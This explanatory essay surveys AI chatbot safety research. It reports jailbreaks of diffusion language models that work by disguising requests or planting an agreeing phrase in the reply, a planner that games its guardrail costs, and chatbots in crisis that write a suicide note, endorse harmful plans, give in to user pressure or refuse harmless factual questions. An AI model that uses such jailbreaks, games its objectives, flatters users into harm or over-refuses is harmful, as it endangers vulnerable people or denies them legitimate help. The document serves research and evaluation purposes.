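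The resistance largely disappears when a harmful request is part of a larger, harmless-looking text that the model has to complete. On one benchmark, this disguise raised the attack success rate from 15% for plain requests to 86% in LLaDA, and from 0% to 33% in Dream. It also worked on five of ten requests to Google's Gemini Diffusion, but that sample is too small to give a reliable rate. The measured factor stayed close to 1 in these attacks, so the unsafe drafts did not fade. This is probably because the model fits each blank to the text around it, and the surrounding structure favours a completion over a refusal. Similar disguises also work on left-to-right models, so diffusion may only worsen an existing weakness.

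Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, found a weakness that does depend on seeing both sides. They fixed an agreeing phrase somewhere in the blank reply before the first pass, then let the model fill in the rest:

| Model | No phrase | Phrase at the start | Phrase three-quarters through |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 1.3% unsafe | 93.9% unsafe | 29.7% unsafe |
| Dream-v0-Instruct-7B | 1.9% | 74.1% | 5.1% |

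In LLaDA, a diffusion model, a phrase three-quarters of the way through the reply made unsafe replies 23 times as common. In a left-to-right model, the phrase could not have affected the words before it. Safety training acts mostly on the opening words in left-to-right models, and mostly on the first tokens the model keeps, wherever they are, in diffusion models. Changing the order of writing therefore moved the weak point without removing it, probably because in both designs the rest of the reply has to fit what is already there.

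The models often came close to refusing. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies, a refusal word was at some point the leading candidate for one of the first 16 positions, but the program kept one in only 4%. Wang and colleagues therefore made the program keep a refusal word if the signal stays strong for three passes. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, unsafe replies fell from 28.8% to 23.3% in LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% in Dream. Scores for arithmetic and news classification barely changed, but those tasks don't test whether the models had begun to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

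Li and colleagues' defence, DiffuGuard, recovers more. It chooses which tokens to keep by combining each token's confidence with a random number. If the two have equal weight, a refusal with a confidence of 0.7 will be chosen over an agreement with 0.9 about a third of the time, instead of never. Randomness makes the writing worse, so the random number's weight is largest in the first pass and falls to zero by the last.

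DiffuGuard then inspects each block of text by comparing the network's internal activity for the whole message with its activity for the bare request, on the theory that a disguise makes the two diverge. If they differ too much, it blanks out the unsafe parts and has the model rewrite them with harmful tokens made less likely. Across four models and six kinds of attack, the attacks' average success rate fell from 47.9% to 14.7%. However, the inspection has to separate the bare request from its disguise, which may be hard in an unlabelled message.

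### Planning with a world model

Yann LeCun's alternative to next-token prediction changes the training objective, the data and the way a system chooses its output. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he defines a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. A planner can then search for a sequence of actions that leads to a desired result.

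LeCun wants the model to learn largely from video and other sensor data. No system can predict every pixel of a future video frame, so his design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns each observation into a more abstract description and predicts the next description. For a ball rolling off a table, the description might include the ball's position and speed but omit the reflections on its surface. Training has to prevent the model from giving every observation the same description, because its predictions would then always be correct but carry no information.

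LeCun interprets this kind of learning in terms of energy. An energy function gives low numbers to combinations that resemble the training data and high numbers to the rest, and a system can produce an output by searching for one with low energy. Such a function is no more truthful than its data. If it learned from the text in the Canberra example, "Sydney" would get a fairly low energy too. The safety in LeCun's proposal comes from further costs that developers add. His 2024 lecture slides divide these into costs for the task and guardrail costs, which developers fix in advance. The planner solves

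$$\min_{a_0,\ldots,a_{T-1}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ C_{\text{task}}(s_t) + C_{\text{guard}}(s_t) \right], \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

where $a_t$ is an action, $s_t$ is the predicted state and $f$ is the world model.

Suppose a robot has to carry hot coffee past a child. Its task penalty is one point per second, and its guardrail penalty is 100 points times the predicted chance that its arm touches the child. Going straight takes 10 seconds with a 10% chance of contact, for a total of 20. Going around takes 16 seconds with a 0.1% chance, for a total of 16.1, so the robot goes around.

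LeCun argues that, for safety, an AI system should predict the effects of its actions before it takes them. At a lecture that Brown University reported in April 2026, he said that almost no current AI agents can do this, and that acting without this ability might be dangerous. A planner that predicts outcomes with a world model would also apply its guardrails to every plan it considers, including plans for situations that no training example covered. Developers could change a guardrail without retraining the world model. A language model's refusals, by contrast, depend on probabilities that a cleverly worded context can shift.

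But the planner minimises the costs as written. The guardrail above covers only contact with the robot's arm, not spilled coffee. If the robot can go straight with its arm tucked in, the chance of contact might be 0.5% and the chance of scalding the child 20%. That plan has a total cost of 10.5 points, so the robot chooses it. This is the same kind of fault as reward hacking, except that it can appear during planning, even in a system whose training went perfectly.

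Even a complete list of harms needs a weight for each one. If the robot loses 100 points for touching the child and one point for each second it takes, it will accept a 10% chance of contact whenever that saves more than 10 seconds. A strict limit on risk would prevent this, but someone would still have to define contact, harm and every other term in the limit.

Searching harder can also make prediction errors more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally fast and all carry a 10% risk, but the world model wrongly rates ten of them as harmless. A robot that picked a plan at random would choose one of those ten 1% of the time, while a planner that picked the plan with the lowest predicted risk would always choose one. A guardrail also can't respond to anything the abstract description leaves out. A model that drops unpredictable details may drop a child's sudden movements, because they are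 hard to predict.

There is little public evidence on these questions. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported the theory behind JEPA but showed that current models remain brittle. This matters for safety because a guardrail that acts on a model's predictions can't be more reliable than those predictions. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, describes a paper of 29 October in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero conclude that a small model well-supplied with training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. The paper is about what models represent, not whether they act safely.

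The most relevant work addresses errors in the world model. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a method, developed by LeCun and three colleagues, that lets a model respond, while planning, to differences between the world and its training, such as an object that is lighter than expected. This could correct some bad predictions, but it would not add the coffee to the robot's list of harms. Researchers have deliberately attacked diffusion models and published the success rates, but no comparable test of guardrail costs in a large world-model system appears to be public as of December 2026.

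The proposal is hardest to apply to conversation. To choose a reply by its consequences, a chatbot would need to predict how the words will affect the person reading them, and its developers would need an objective that penalizes harm to that person. A model learns little about either from video of falling objects.

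## What a conversation loses when the other side is not a person

A chatbot that chose its replies based on their consequences would have to predict how its words affect the reader. People can manage with much less accurate predictions because they can watch how the other person reacts and correct themselves.

Suppose someone tells a friend, "I can't do this any more." The friend may not know whether "this" means a job, a marriage or being alive. A good listener notices the ambiguity, asks about it, and corrects a wrong guess. The listener also remembers the answer next week, brings in someone else if the danger looks serious, and is accountable for what they said. A language model can do some of these things, and the product built around the model can do more, but some still require a person.

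### How people repair a conversation

For *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues recorded relatives and friends talking informally in 12 languages, including Icelandic and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours, they counted 2,053 times when a listener signalled trouble with what someone had just said, about one every 1.4 minutes.

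Nearly all of these signals were of three types. "Huh?" shows only that something went wrong, "Who?" identifies the missing part, and "She had a boy?" offers a guess for the speaker to confirm. Listeners generally chose the most specific type they could and tended to become more specific if the first attempt failed. On average, the question and the fix together were no longer than the remark that caused the trouble.

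Quick clarifying questions are worth asking even when a misunderstanding is unlikely. If a question takes 10 seconds and a wrong answer wastes two minutes, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of misunderstanding is above about 8%. If a misunderstanding could kill someone, the question is worth asking at almost any level of doubt.

People don't always meet this standard. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that users often start repairs but leave them unfinished. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied a building task in which one player instructs another. When an instruction was ambiguous, people rarely asked for clarification and usually guessed, whereas language models sometimes asked first.

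### Do chatbots notice trouble and ask?

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared logs from two chatbot services with conversations in which a person played the assistant. The table shows how often each kind of turn occurred.

| Kind of turn | With a chatbot | With a human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
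| User asks for or offers clarification | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant asks for or offers clarification | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant gives much more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

The study's best-known result, that chatbots clarify a third as often as humans, compares chatbots with their own users. The human assistants clarified just as rarely as the chatbots did, perhaps because they were handling fairly simple tasks, such as bookings. The stronger evidence of a problem is that users had to correct chatbots six times as often.

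Misunderstandings also tended to recur. In one of the logs, 12% of users' first turns signalled a misunderstanding, but after a turn that signalled one, the next turn did so 30% of the time. The first misunderstanding did not necessarily cause the second, because some requests are hard.

Newer models still seldom ask questions when a request is unclear. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, took real requests to a commercial assistant and removed information from them, so that "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points" might become "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question in response to fewer than 11% of the vaguest versions.

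The researchers describe the ability to ask as "suppressed rather than absent", because instructing the open model Qwen3.5-27B to ask questions raised the share of vague requests on which it did so from roughly 2% to between 38% and 47%. But it also asked questions on roughly 43% of the complete requests, so the instruction had made it more willing to ask without teaching it when to. Training that rewarded useful questions did teach it when to ask, and the trained model asked questions on roughly 88% to 91% of the vague requests and only 5% of the complete ones. The simulated user always cooperated, so these figures are probably higher than they would be with real people.

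Software around the model can also help. Shaikh and colleagues trained a second program to predict from a user's first message whether the conversation would run into trouble and, if so, to instruct the model to ask for clarification. A small Llama model with this program responded appropriately to 54% of test requests, while models without it averaged 23%.

Agents that carry out tasks ask the user questions more often. *MultiVerse* (2026) withheld information that agents needed, and the share of tasks in which they consulted the user ranged from 48% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 96% for OpenAI's Astra. But their messages to the user did not always request the missing information. Of 30 sampled first messages from Claude Fable 5, 22 did, and some of the others reported that the task was complete after the model had guessed a value.

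Questions matter more in emotional support than in bookings. A professional who hears a hint of suicidal thoughts asks questions to find out how serious the risk is. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the opening of real support conversations and used it to generate the supporter's next message. Follow-up questions appeared in 11% of the model's messages, compared with 28% of the human supporters' messages. Questions about what the person meant appeared in none of the model's messages and 3% of the humans'.

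Preference training may be one cause, according to the same study. In a set of answer pairs used for this training, 18% of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 14% of the preferred ones. Further preference training on these pairs made a small model's questions and acknowledgments match the human supporters' less well, while supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect. Someone comparing two single replies may well prefer the one that answers immediately, even if a question would have led to a better conversation.

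### When the user tries to repair it

A user can also start the repair. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) tested five models on mathematics problems, about half of which had no answer. Asked how many crayons Faye has if she puts −6 crayons in each of 16 rows, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered −96. The models solved 85% to 98% of the ordinary problems but responded correctly to only 18% to 45% of the impossible ones.

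The researchers then challenged every answer, right or wrong. GPT-4o kept about three quarters of its wrong answers to the impossible problems. A version of DeepSeek-R1 abandoned between 31% and 43% of its correct answers to ordinary problems. When the researchers suggested a deliberately wrong answer by asking "Shouldn't it be 36?", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 36 to 1,127 of the 2,600 impossible problems.

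Asking a person "Are you sure?" is useful because their answer usually depends on whether they have good reason to be sure. With these models, the answer depended heavily on which one the user was talking to. The models are now old and the test covered only mathematics, but most users wouldn't know how their own assistant behaves when challenged.

Users may also challenge a machine less readily. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people made fewer attempts to clear up misunderstandings when they knew they were talking to an artificial agent. The high rate of corrections in the chatbot logs is consistent with this finding because it includes only the misunderstandings that users noticed and bothered to correct.

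Misunderstandings can spread further when both sides use AI assistants. Abbaschian imagines a head of state who tells an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry but doesn't say whether the ministry should prepare for an action or carry it out. The assistant picks the more drastic reading, the ministry's assistant treats the letter as an order, and the minister reads a summary that contains no sign of doubt. A human secretary at any of these steps might have asked what the leader meant.

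### Why repeating a refusal may not reduce the risk

If a person in danger asks for harmful information, a refusal may gain valuable time. But it doesn't change why the person asked, what they already have at home, or whether anyone else knows they are in danger.

A second identical refusal adds almost nothing, because the first already withheld the information. It mainly shows the user that another message will get the same reply. The user may then close the window or look elsewhere, leaving the conversation with the model, the one participant they had told about the danger.

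Suppose 100 people at risk each receive the same refusal three times, and 70 of them leave. A test that counts harmful replies records 100 successes. The score would be the same no matter how many of the 70 then phoned a friend.

When an attempt fails, human listeners tend to become more specific instead, as the recordings from 12 languages show. A chatbot could likewise keep withholding the information but change the rest of its reply, for instance by asking what happened today and whether anyone is nearby. Its tendency to continue in the style of its earlier replies makes this less likely.

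Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, tested chatbots with simulated users who became more emotional and more defiant as the conversation went on. The chatbots generally stayed polite and safe in tone, but their replies could become repetitive or rigidly moralising. Some showed so much sympathy that they stopped challenging a harmful plan. Both failures became more likely as emotions rose. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show what happens to a real person after such a reply.

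### Remembering and calling in others

Within one conversation, a language model can refer to everything that still fits in its context. It can use something from last week's conversation only if the product stored it and supplies it again. Some services do this, but users may have switched the feature off or may not know whether they have it.

A friend also notices when messages stop. A language model computes nothing until a program runs it, so it can't detect on its own that someone has gone quiet. A company could have its software send a message after two days of silence, but the software couldn't go to the person's home to check on them.

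The model can write down a helpline number and urge the user to call it, but it can contact someone itself only if developers have connected a tool for that. A product can also scan conversations for signs of danger, alert a parent or a contact the user has chosen, or transfer the conversation to staff. Shaikh and colleagues describe an earlier example of such a transfer, a telephone system from 2007 that predicted when a caller's conversation with the machine would fail and transferred the caller to a receptionist first.

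Such a system needs enough staff to read the conversations it flags. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, and 1,000 of them involve serious danger. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will send staff about 10,900 conversations a day, of which 900 involve serious danger. If each takes ten minutes to read, the service needs about 230 people working eight-hour shifts each day.

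Human oversight only works if staff keep paying attention. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 reported incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. In some, supervision had lapsed while the system still seemed to be working normally. Failed handovers to a person were a recurring problem. They conclude that what people can see, stop or undo depends on how a company deploys a system as well as on the model, so the same model can be safer in one product than in another.

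In many places, professional rules allow or require therapists to break confidentiality when a client is in serious danger. Zainab Iftikhar, a computer scientist at Brown University, points out in CORDIS's *I don't need a therapist, I have ChatGPT* that therapists answer to governing boards and can be liable for malpractice, while no established regulatory framework covers the same violations by chatbots. Lawmakers have begun to regulate companion chatbots, and people can sue the companies that run them. But a company's liability for a product differs from a therapist's duty to a particular client, whom the therapist knows and must consider before harm occurs.

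### Can a chatbot apologise?

In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that an earlier answer had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry" and wanted to "make things right". The conversation contained no record of the earlier answer and nothing to show whether the complaint was true.

The philosopher Nick Smith lists twelve features of a full apology, including that the person apologising accepts responsibility, has the standing to do so, and commits to not repeating the wrong. Magnus and colleagues compare Copilot's reply to the recorded apology that callers hear while on hold with a bank. Copilot's wording is more personal, but its reply still lacks most of the features that make an apology meaningful.

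Whether a chatbot can apologise depends on more than whether it can feel sorry. An apology is an act, like a promise, that changes what the speaker owes the listener. A chatbot that apologises today may make the same mistake tomorrow in a new conversation. If it does better, the reason will be an update or a different prompt, not the apology. It will also usually apologise to anyone who complains, so its apology isn't good evidence that something went wrong.

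One reply is that users can treat the apology as a useful fiction, just as they might treat a chatbot's factual statements as if someone had asserted them. Magnus and colleagues answer that treating "Canberra is the capital" as testimony can teach the user something about Australia, whereas treating "I'm sorry" as an apology only adds to the fiction about the chatbot. They accept that users could learn something from apologies if chatbots apologised only for real errors, and more strongly for serious ones.

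Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, objects to calling the whole exchange with a chatbot a simulation. A simulated storm produces no rain, but a computer that multiplies two numbers actually multiplies them, and Denis argues that conversation is more like multiplication. If a researcher proposes a hypothesis, the chatbot objects, and the researcher revises it in response, the exchange has done what conversations do. Unlike a book, which can also change a reader's mind, the chatbot can reply to the reader's objections.

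Denis distinguishes two kinds of reciprocity. Chatbots take part in the first, in which each contribution affects the next. The second requires that each speaker can be held to what they said, and Denis agrees that we can't assume this of a language model. The two positions are therefore compatible. A teenager who confides in a chatbot may come to see themselves differently, for better or worse, with no one on the other side accountable for the change.

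A company can answer for its chatbot's faults, at least partly, by admitting them, paying compensation and changing the product. These are the parts of an apology that commit someone to something. The chatbot's own apology may even prevent a fix, if a user accepts it and never reports the fault to anyone who could correct it.

### Three different absences

"There is nobody on the other side" can mean that no person composes the replies, that no person supervises them, or that no third party knows the conversation is happening. Familiar arrangements differ in which of these are true.

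| Arrangement | A person composes the replies | Someone supervises | A third party may know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private talk with a friend | Yes | No | No, unless the friend tells someone |
| Helpline with volunteers and a supervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot with no review or alerts | No | No | No |
| Chatbot whose staff review flagged conversations | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Chatbot that alerts a chosen contact | No | No | Sometimes |

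A private talk with a friend shares two of the absences with an unsupervised chatbot, yet most people would consider it safer. The friend can end either absence at any time with a phone call. Those two absences are therefore more dangerous when no person is composing the replies.

The remedies also differ. Better training can improve the replies, but parents still won't know when something is wrong. An alert can notify them, but it won't correct a bad reply the child has already read. Supervision might do both, though it would require strangers to read private conversations.

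### What people gain from the absence

Some users prefer a chatbot because it isn't a person. Someone ashamed of a debt, an addiction or a frightening thought may find it easier to describe to a machine, which won't look shocked, gossip or treat them differently at work. A chatbot is also available at 3 a.m., when the realistic alternative is often no conversation, and in that case it would be unfair to compare it with an attentive therapist.

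Telling a machine first may help someone find the words to tell a person later, or it may replace telling a person. Deng and colleagues cite a four-week randomised trial that linked heavy chatbot use with more loneliness and dependency, though lonely people may also use chatbots more.

Alerts can reduce this benefit, because people may say less if they know that someone could find out. Suppose 300 people in danger confide in a private chatbot, and it persuades 60 of them to contact someone. If the chatbot instead sends alerts, and half of those who confide in it then get help from someone, only 120 people need to confide in it for 60 to get help. In this invented example, alerts do better if they put off fewer than 60% of users. Choosing well between these designs requires measuring how much alerts discourage people from confiding. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and the comfort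 of the conversation itself.

Asking more questions has a similar drawback. Both of Shaikh's teams warn that frequent questions may draw out private information the chatbot doesn't need. Zhang and colleagues recommend that products limit what a model may ask about and make it easy for users to decline.

### Which losses come from next-token prediction

The failure to ask is the loss most closely tied to how developers train language models, but next-token prediction is at most a partial cause. Qwen3.5-27B learned to ask at the right times, even though it still writes one token at a time. Pretraining may contribute something, since Shaikh and colleagues note that models already tend to follow instructions before anyone trains them to. Web text presumably also contains few of the quick repairs that fill spoken conversation, and post-training on single questions and complete answers then does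 little to teach models these repairs.

Poor responses to a user's correction also depend partly on later training, which can make a model more or less willing to give way.

Memory across conversations, contact with other people and responsibility depend on things other than next-token prediction. A diffusion model or a planner with a world model would also need stored records to remember a user, alerts to reach other people and staff to take responsibility. A bank's recorded apology places no obligation on the recording either, even though the recording predicts no tokens.

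Language models make this last absence harder to notice. A caller on hold knows that the apology is a recording because every caller hears the same words. A model trained on millions of human apologies can produce one that fits the user's complaint, and Magnus and colleagues warn that users may mistake it for a real apology.

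## What happened when chatbots failed people in crisis

Many people in crisis already confide in chatbots. The evidence on what happens to them comes from individual deaths, tests with simulated users, and a company's audit of real conversations.

### Two deaths

Sophie Rottenberg, a former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist had not known she was suicidal. Months later, the friend looked through Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. Rottenberg's mother shared them with NPR, whose account appears in MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

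Rottenberg used ChatGPT mostly for everyday tasks such as recipes and cover letters. She had also given it a prompt from Reddit that made it play a therapist called Harry. When she mentioned suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and set out six steps, including seeing a professional, making a safety plan and calling or texting 988, the US crisis line. It is unclear whether she contacted the line. ChatGPT twice refused to write her a suicide note, but wrote one the third time she asked.

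The log does not show what would have happened without ChatGPT. Laura Reiley believes that the people around her daughter would have known more about her distress. That is possible, though people hid suicidal thoughts from families and therapists long before chatbots existed.

Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log, said she would have discussed the suicidal thoughts first, asking when they had come that day and what had happened just before. ChatGPT didn't ask these questions or explore why Rottenberg wouldn't tell her therapist. Whiteside, who struggled with suicidal thoughts as a young adult, said that many people in this situation do find someone they can trust, and that ChatGPT could have told Rottenberg so.

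Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm content, yet nobody intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts of the chatbot's replies could be true, since Rottenberg's log contains both good advice and a serious failure. OpenAI acknowledged when the Raines sued that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

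*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes the lawsuits over such deaths as unadjudicated allegations that can't show how common the harm is or what caused it. The cases that reach court are also a selected sample, because a family has to find the conversations, believe that they contributed to the death and decide to sue. Lawsuits also leave out conversations in which a chatbot helped, for example by persuading someone to phone a friend.

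Many other users also tell nobody but the chatbot. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) cites a representative survey from late 2025 in which 19.2% of US adolescents and young adults had used chatbots for mental health advice, and most of them had not told anyone.

### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and revised a checklist for each conversation, usually one that a language model had drafted from their notes. The most important items were worth the most points, and a reply that earned 90 points on a typical 120-point checklist would score 75%. Three language models marked the replies, and their majority verdicts agreed with individual clinicians slightly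 better than the clinicians agreed with one another.

The median model scored 71% and the best, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88%. The results varied greatly between different parts of the task:

| What the reply had to do | Median model | Best result by any model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98% | 99% |
| Avoid harmful content | 95% | 97% |
| Respond with compassion | 85% | 97% |
| Recognise the crisis | 83% | 93% |
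| Give usable sources of help | 70% | 87% |
| Calm the situation | 46% | 75% |

Most of these models would do well on a test that counts only harmful replies, but they did worse at giving help and calming the situation.

The study's best-known figure is that models missed at least one recommended step towards help in 35.3% of the conversations where they had fully recognised the crisis. But when Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step, they found that the model had offered some route to human help in 94.5% and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. It offered no route at any point in 5.5%, which is equivalent to about 2% of all the conversations where the model fully recognised the crisis.

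But in 18% of the examined conversations, the model's final reply offered no route to help, sometimes because the model had mentioned one earlier and did not repeat it. The 35.3% also excludes conversations in which the model failed to recognise the crisis fully. Judging by the study's counts, this happened about a third of the time.

Longer replies tended to score higher. The top model's replies had a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 across the models, and a simple adjustment for length moved the model from first to seventh. The extra length may not help someone in distress. Reiley thinks her daughter found ChatGPT's advice easy to ignore because it came as "a lot of bullet points".

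One model returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. Its reply was empty in 34.2% of conversations about escalating distress, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. On a test that gives credit for refusals, each empty reply would count as a success.

Next-token prediction alone can't explain these results, because the lowest-scoring model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 41%, less than half the best model's score. Lack of ability doesn't explain most of the failures either. For each checklist item that a model had failed, Rein and colleagues showed the model a reply that met the requirement and asked whether it was the better message to send. About 85% of the lost points were for requirements that the model could apply correctly after reading them, but didn't treat as making a reply better when it hadn't read them. Only 4% were for requirements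 that the model couldn't apply even after reading them.

This suggests that changes to post-training or instructions could correct many of the omissions. However, the comparison measures models' preferences between finished replies, so it doesn't show why they generated the originals. Models' responses sometimes included arguments that leaving out a referral had been right, and Rein and colleagues leave that judgment to clinicians.

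### How therapists answer the same messages

Golden and Aboujaoude report that Moore and colleagues gave language models and licensed therapists the same clinically sensitive prompts. The therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. The models responded inappropriately to about one prompt in five, about three times the therapists' error rate, and did worst on delusions.

*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, 2025) compared how seventeen therapists and several chatbots answered the same scripted messages, including some from a person with suicidal thoughts. On average, the therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times and made 3.0 suggestions. The chatbots asked 3.4 times and made 7.4 suggestions, and wrote more than three times as many words. These models date from May 2024, but the result resembles what Whiteside saw in Rottenberg's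 log, where a list of advice took the place of questions about her state of mind.

Chatbots can also endorse a bad plan without mentioning suicide. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Replika and several apps marketed as therapy. Clark, a psychiatrist, posed as three troubled teenagers, each of whom asked every chatbot to support two harmful or unwise ideas. The chatbots endorsed the idea in 19 of 60 cases, or 32%.

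Nine of those endorsements were for one idea, a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month and talk to no other human. Without that plan, the endorsement rate would have been about 20%. Three chatbots endorsed her wish to join her AI friends "in eternity", apparently without understanding that she meant suicide. None endorsed trying cocaine. When a 14-year-old boy said that a teacher had asked him on a date, six of the ten didn't suggest that he turn to an adult for support.

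Some chatbots raised concerns at first but gave in when Clark pressed them. This fits their tendency to agree with users, which pretraining and later training both contribute to. One person chose the ideas, played the teenagers and scored the replies, so the 32% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots endorse teenagers' bad ideas. But the study shows that a chatbot can firmly reject an obvious danger and still praise a depressed girl for cutting herself off from everyone.

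### How a conversation becomes harmful

A single reply may look supportive and still make the chatbot's next reply worse. To study this, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, simulated users with five psychological vulnerabilities, including depression, mania and psychosis. They paired each vulnerability with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan, to create 30 users. Each user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. A language model then rated the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

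Scores were highest when the user was vulnerable to psychosis or mania. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score (1.02), GPT-5 had the next lowest (3.02), and Grok 4 had the highest. Claude models also played the users and rated the replies, which could have favoured Claude. When the researchers used GPT-5 for both roles, Claude's score rose to 1.9. They did not repeat this check with the other chatbots. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except in the Grok family.

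Replies became more concerning as conversations went on. The test's design probably explains some of this, because the simulated user was trying to provoke a safety failure and the conversation stopped once it succeeded.

Another experiment in the study gives better evidence that a chatbot's own replies matter. The researchers found the first seriously concerning reply in each of 482 conversations, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Later replies scored on average about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale than in a parallel version with the original reply, and the difference had not significantly faded five turns later. The effect is modest, but it shows that one reply can influence several that follow. A product that caught and replaced the first bad reply before the user saw it might therefore prevent some later ones too.

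Longer conversations can be even harder for chatbots to handle safely. In a study by Rein and colleagues, trained testers held 20 adversarial conversations of about 40 exchanges each with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The testers recorded at least one violation in 18 of them, most often excessive agreement with the user.

The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 chatbot conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. Most still helped too readily with tasks such as writing farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent, the same failure as in Rottenberg's conversation.

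Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports a similar weakness in tests by the company Mpathic. Chatbots generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases, and they missed subtle but important signs of eating disorders.

### Three missed cases in 800

Simulated users may not write the way real people in crisis do. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

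Ash is trained to provide crisis resources, and a separate classifier checks the user's messages and can display a banner with sources of help. The researchers used another language model to search for conversations that might involve suicide or self-harm, then had clinicians read the ones the classifier had missed.

| Group of conversations | Number |
|---|---|
| All conversations in the sample | 20,000 |
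| Flagged by the language model as possibly involving risk | 800 |
| Flagged conversations that the classifier had also caught | 456 |
| Conversations missed by the classifier in which clinicians confirmed a risk | 80 |
| Confirmed cases in which Ash also gave no crisis resources | 3 |

Having two safeguards helped, because Ash gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 cases the classifier missed. The other three involved self-injury without suicidal intent. In one of them, the user later wrote that talking to Ash had made the urge to self-harm go away.

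The often-quoted failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 in 800, is harder to interpret. The 800 include more than 260 conversations in which clinicians found no risk. Even if all 456 that the classifier caught were genuine, there were only 536 cases of risk, which would make the failure rate 0.56%. More importantly, clinicians did not read the other 19,200 conversations. If just one in 1,000 of those contained a risk but no crisis resources, there would be 22 missed cases instead of three. Stamatis and colleagues therefore call their result a lower bound.

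They also compared Ash, without its classifier, with OpenAI's models on 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use. Ash gave harmful responses 6% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-5 and, among the newer models, 52% for GPT-5.1 and 43% for GPT-5.2.

Chatbots can also be too cautious. In another test, the three OpenAI models always gave direct answers to the lowest-risk questions, such as how many people in the United States die by suicide each year. Ash did so only about 5% of the time. A worried parent or a student using Ash to look for these facts would probably have to go elsewhere.

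### How many people are at risk

OpenAI estimates that each week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users clearly indicate that they are planning or intending suicide, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Golden and Aboujaoude apply these rates to about 800 million weekly users, which gives 1.2 million and 560,000 people. With the more recent figure of 900 million users, the estimate for suicidal planning or intent rises to 1.35 million.

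These estimates come from OpenAI's own classifiers, and small errors matter because so few conversations involve a crisis. Wrongly flagging one user in 2,000 would add 450,000 people to the total. The figures also describe ChatGPT's users without measuring its effect on them.

Some users of any product this popular will die by suicide whatever the product does. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, which would mean about 81,000 deaths a year among 900 million people. The number of deaths among users therefore can't show whether chatbots increase or reduce the risk.

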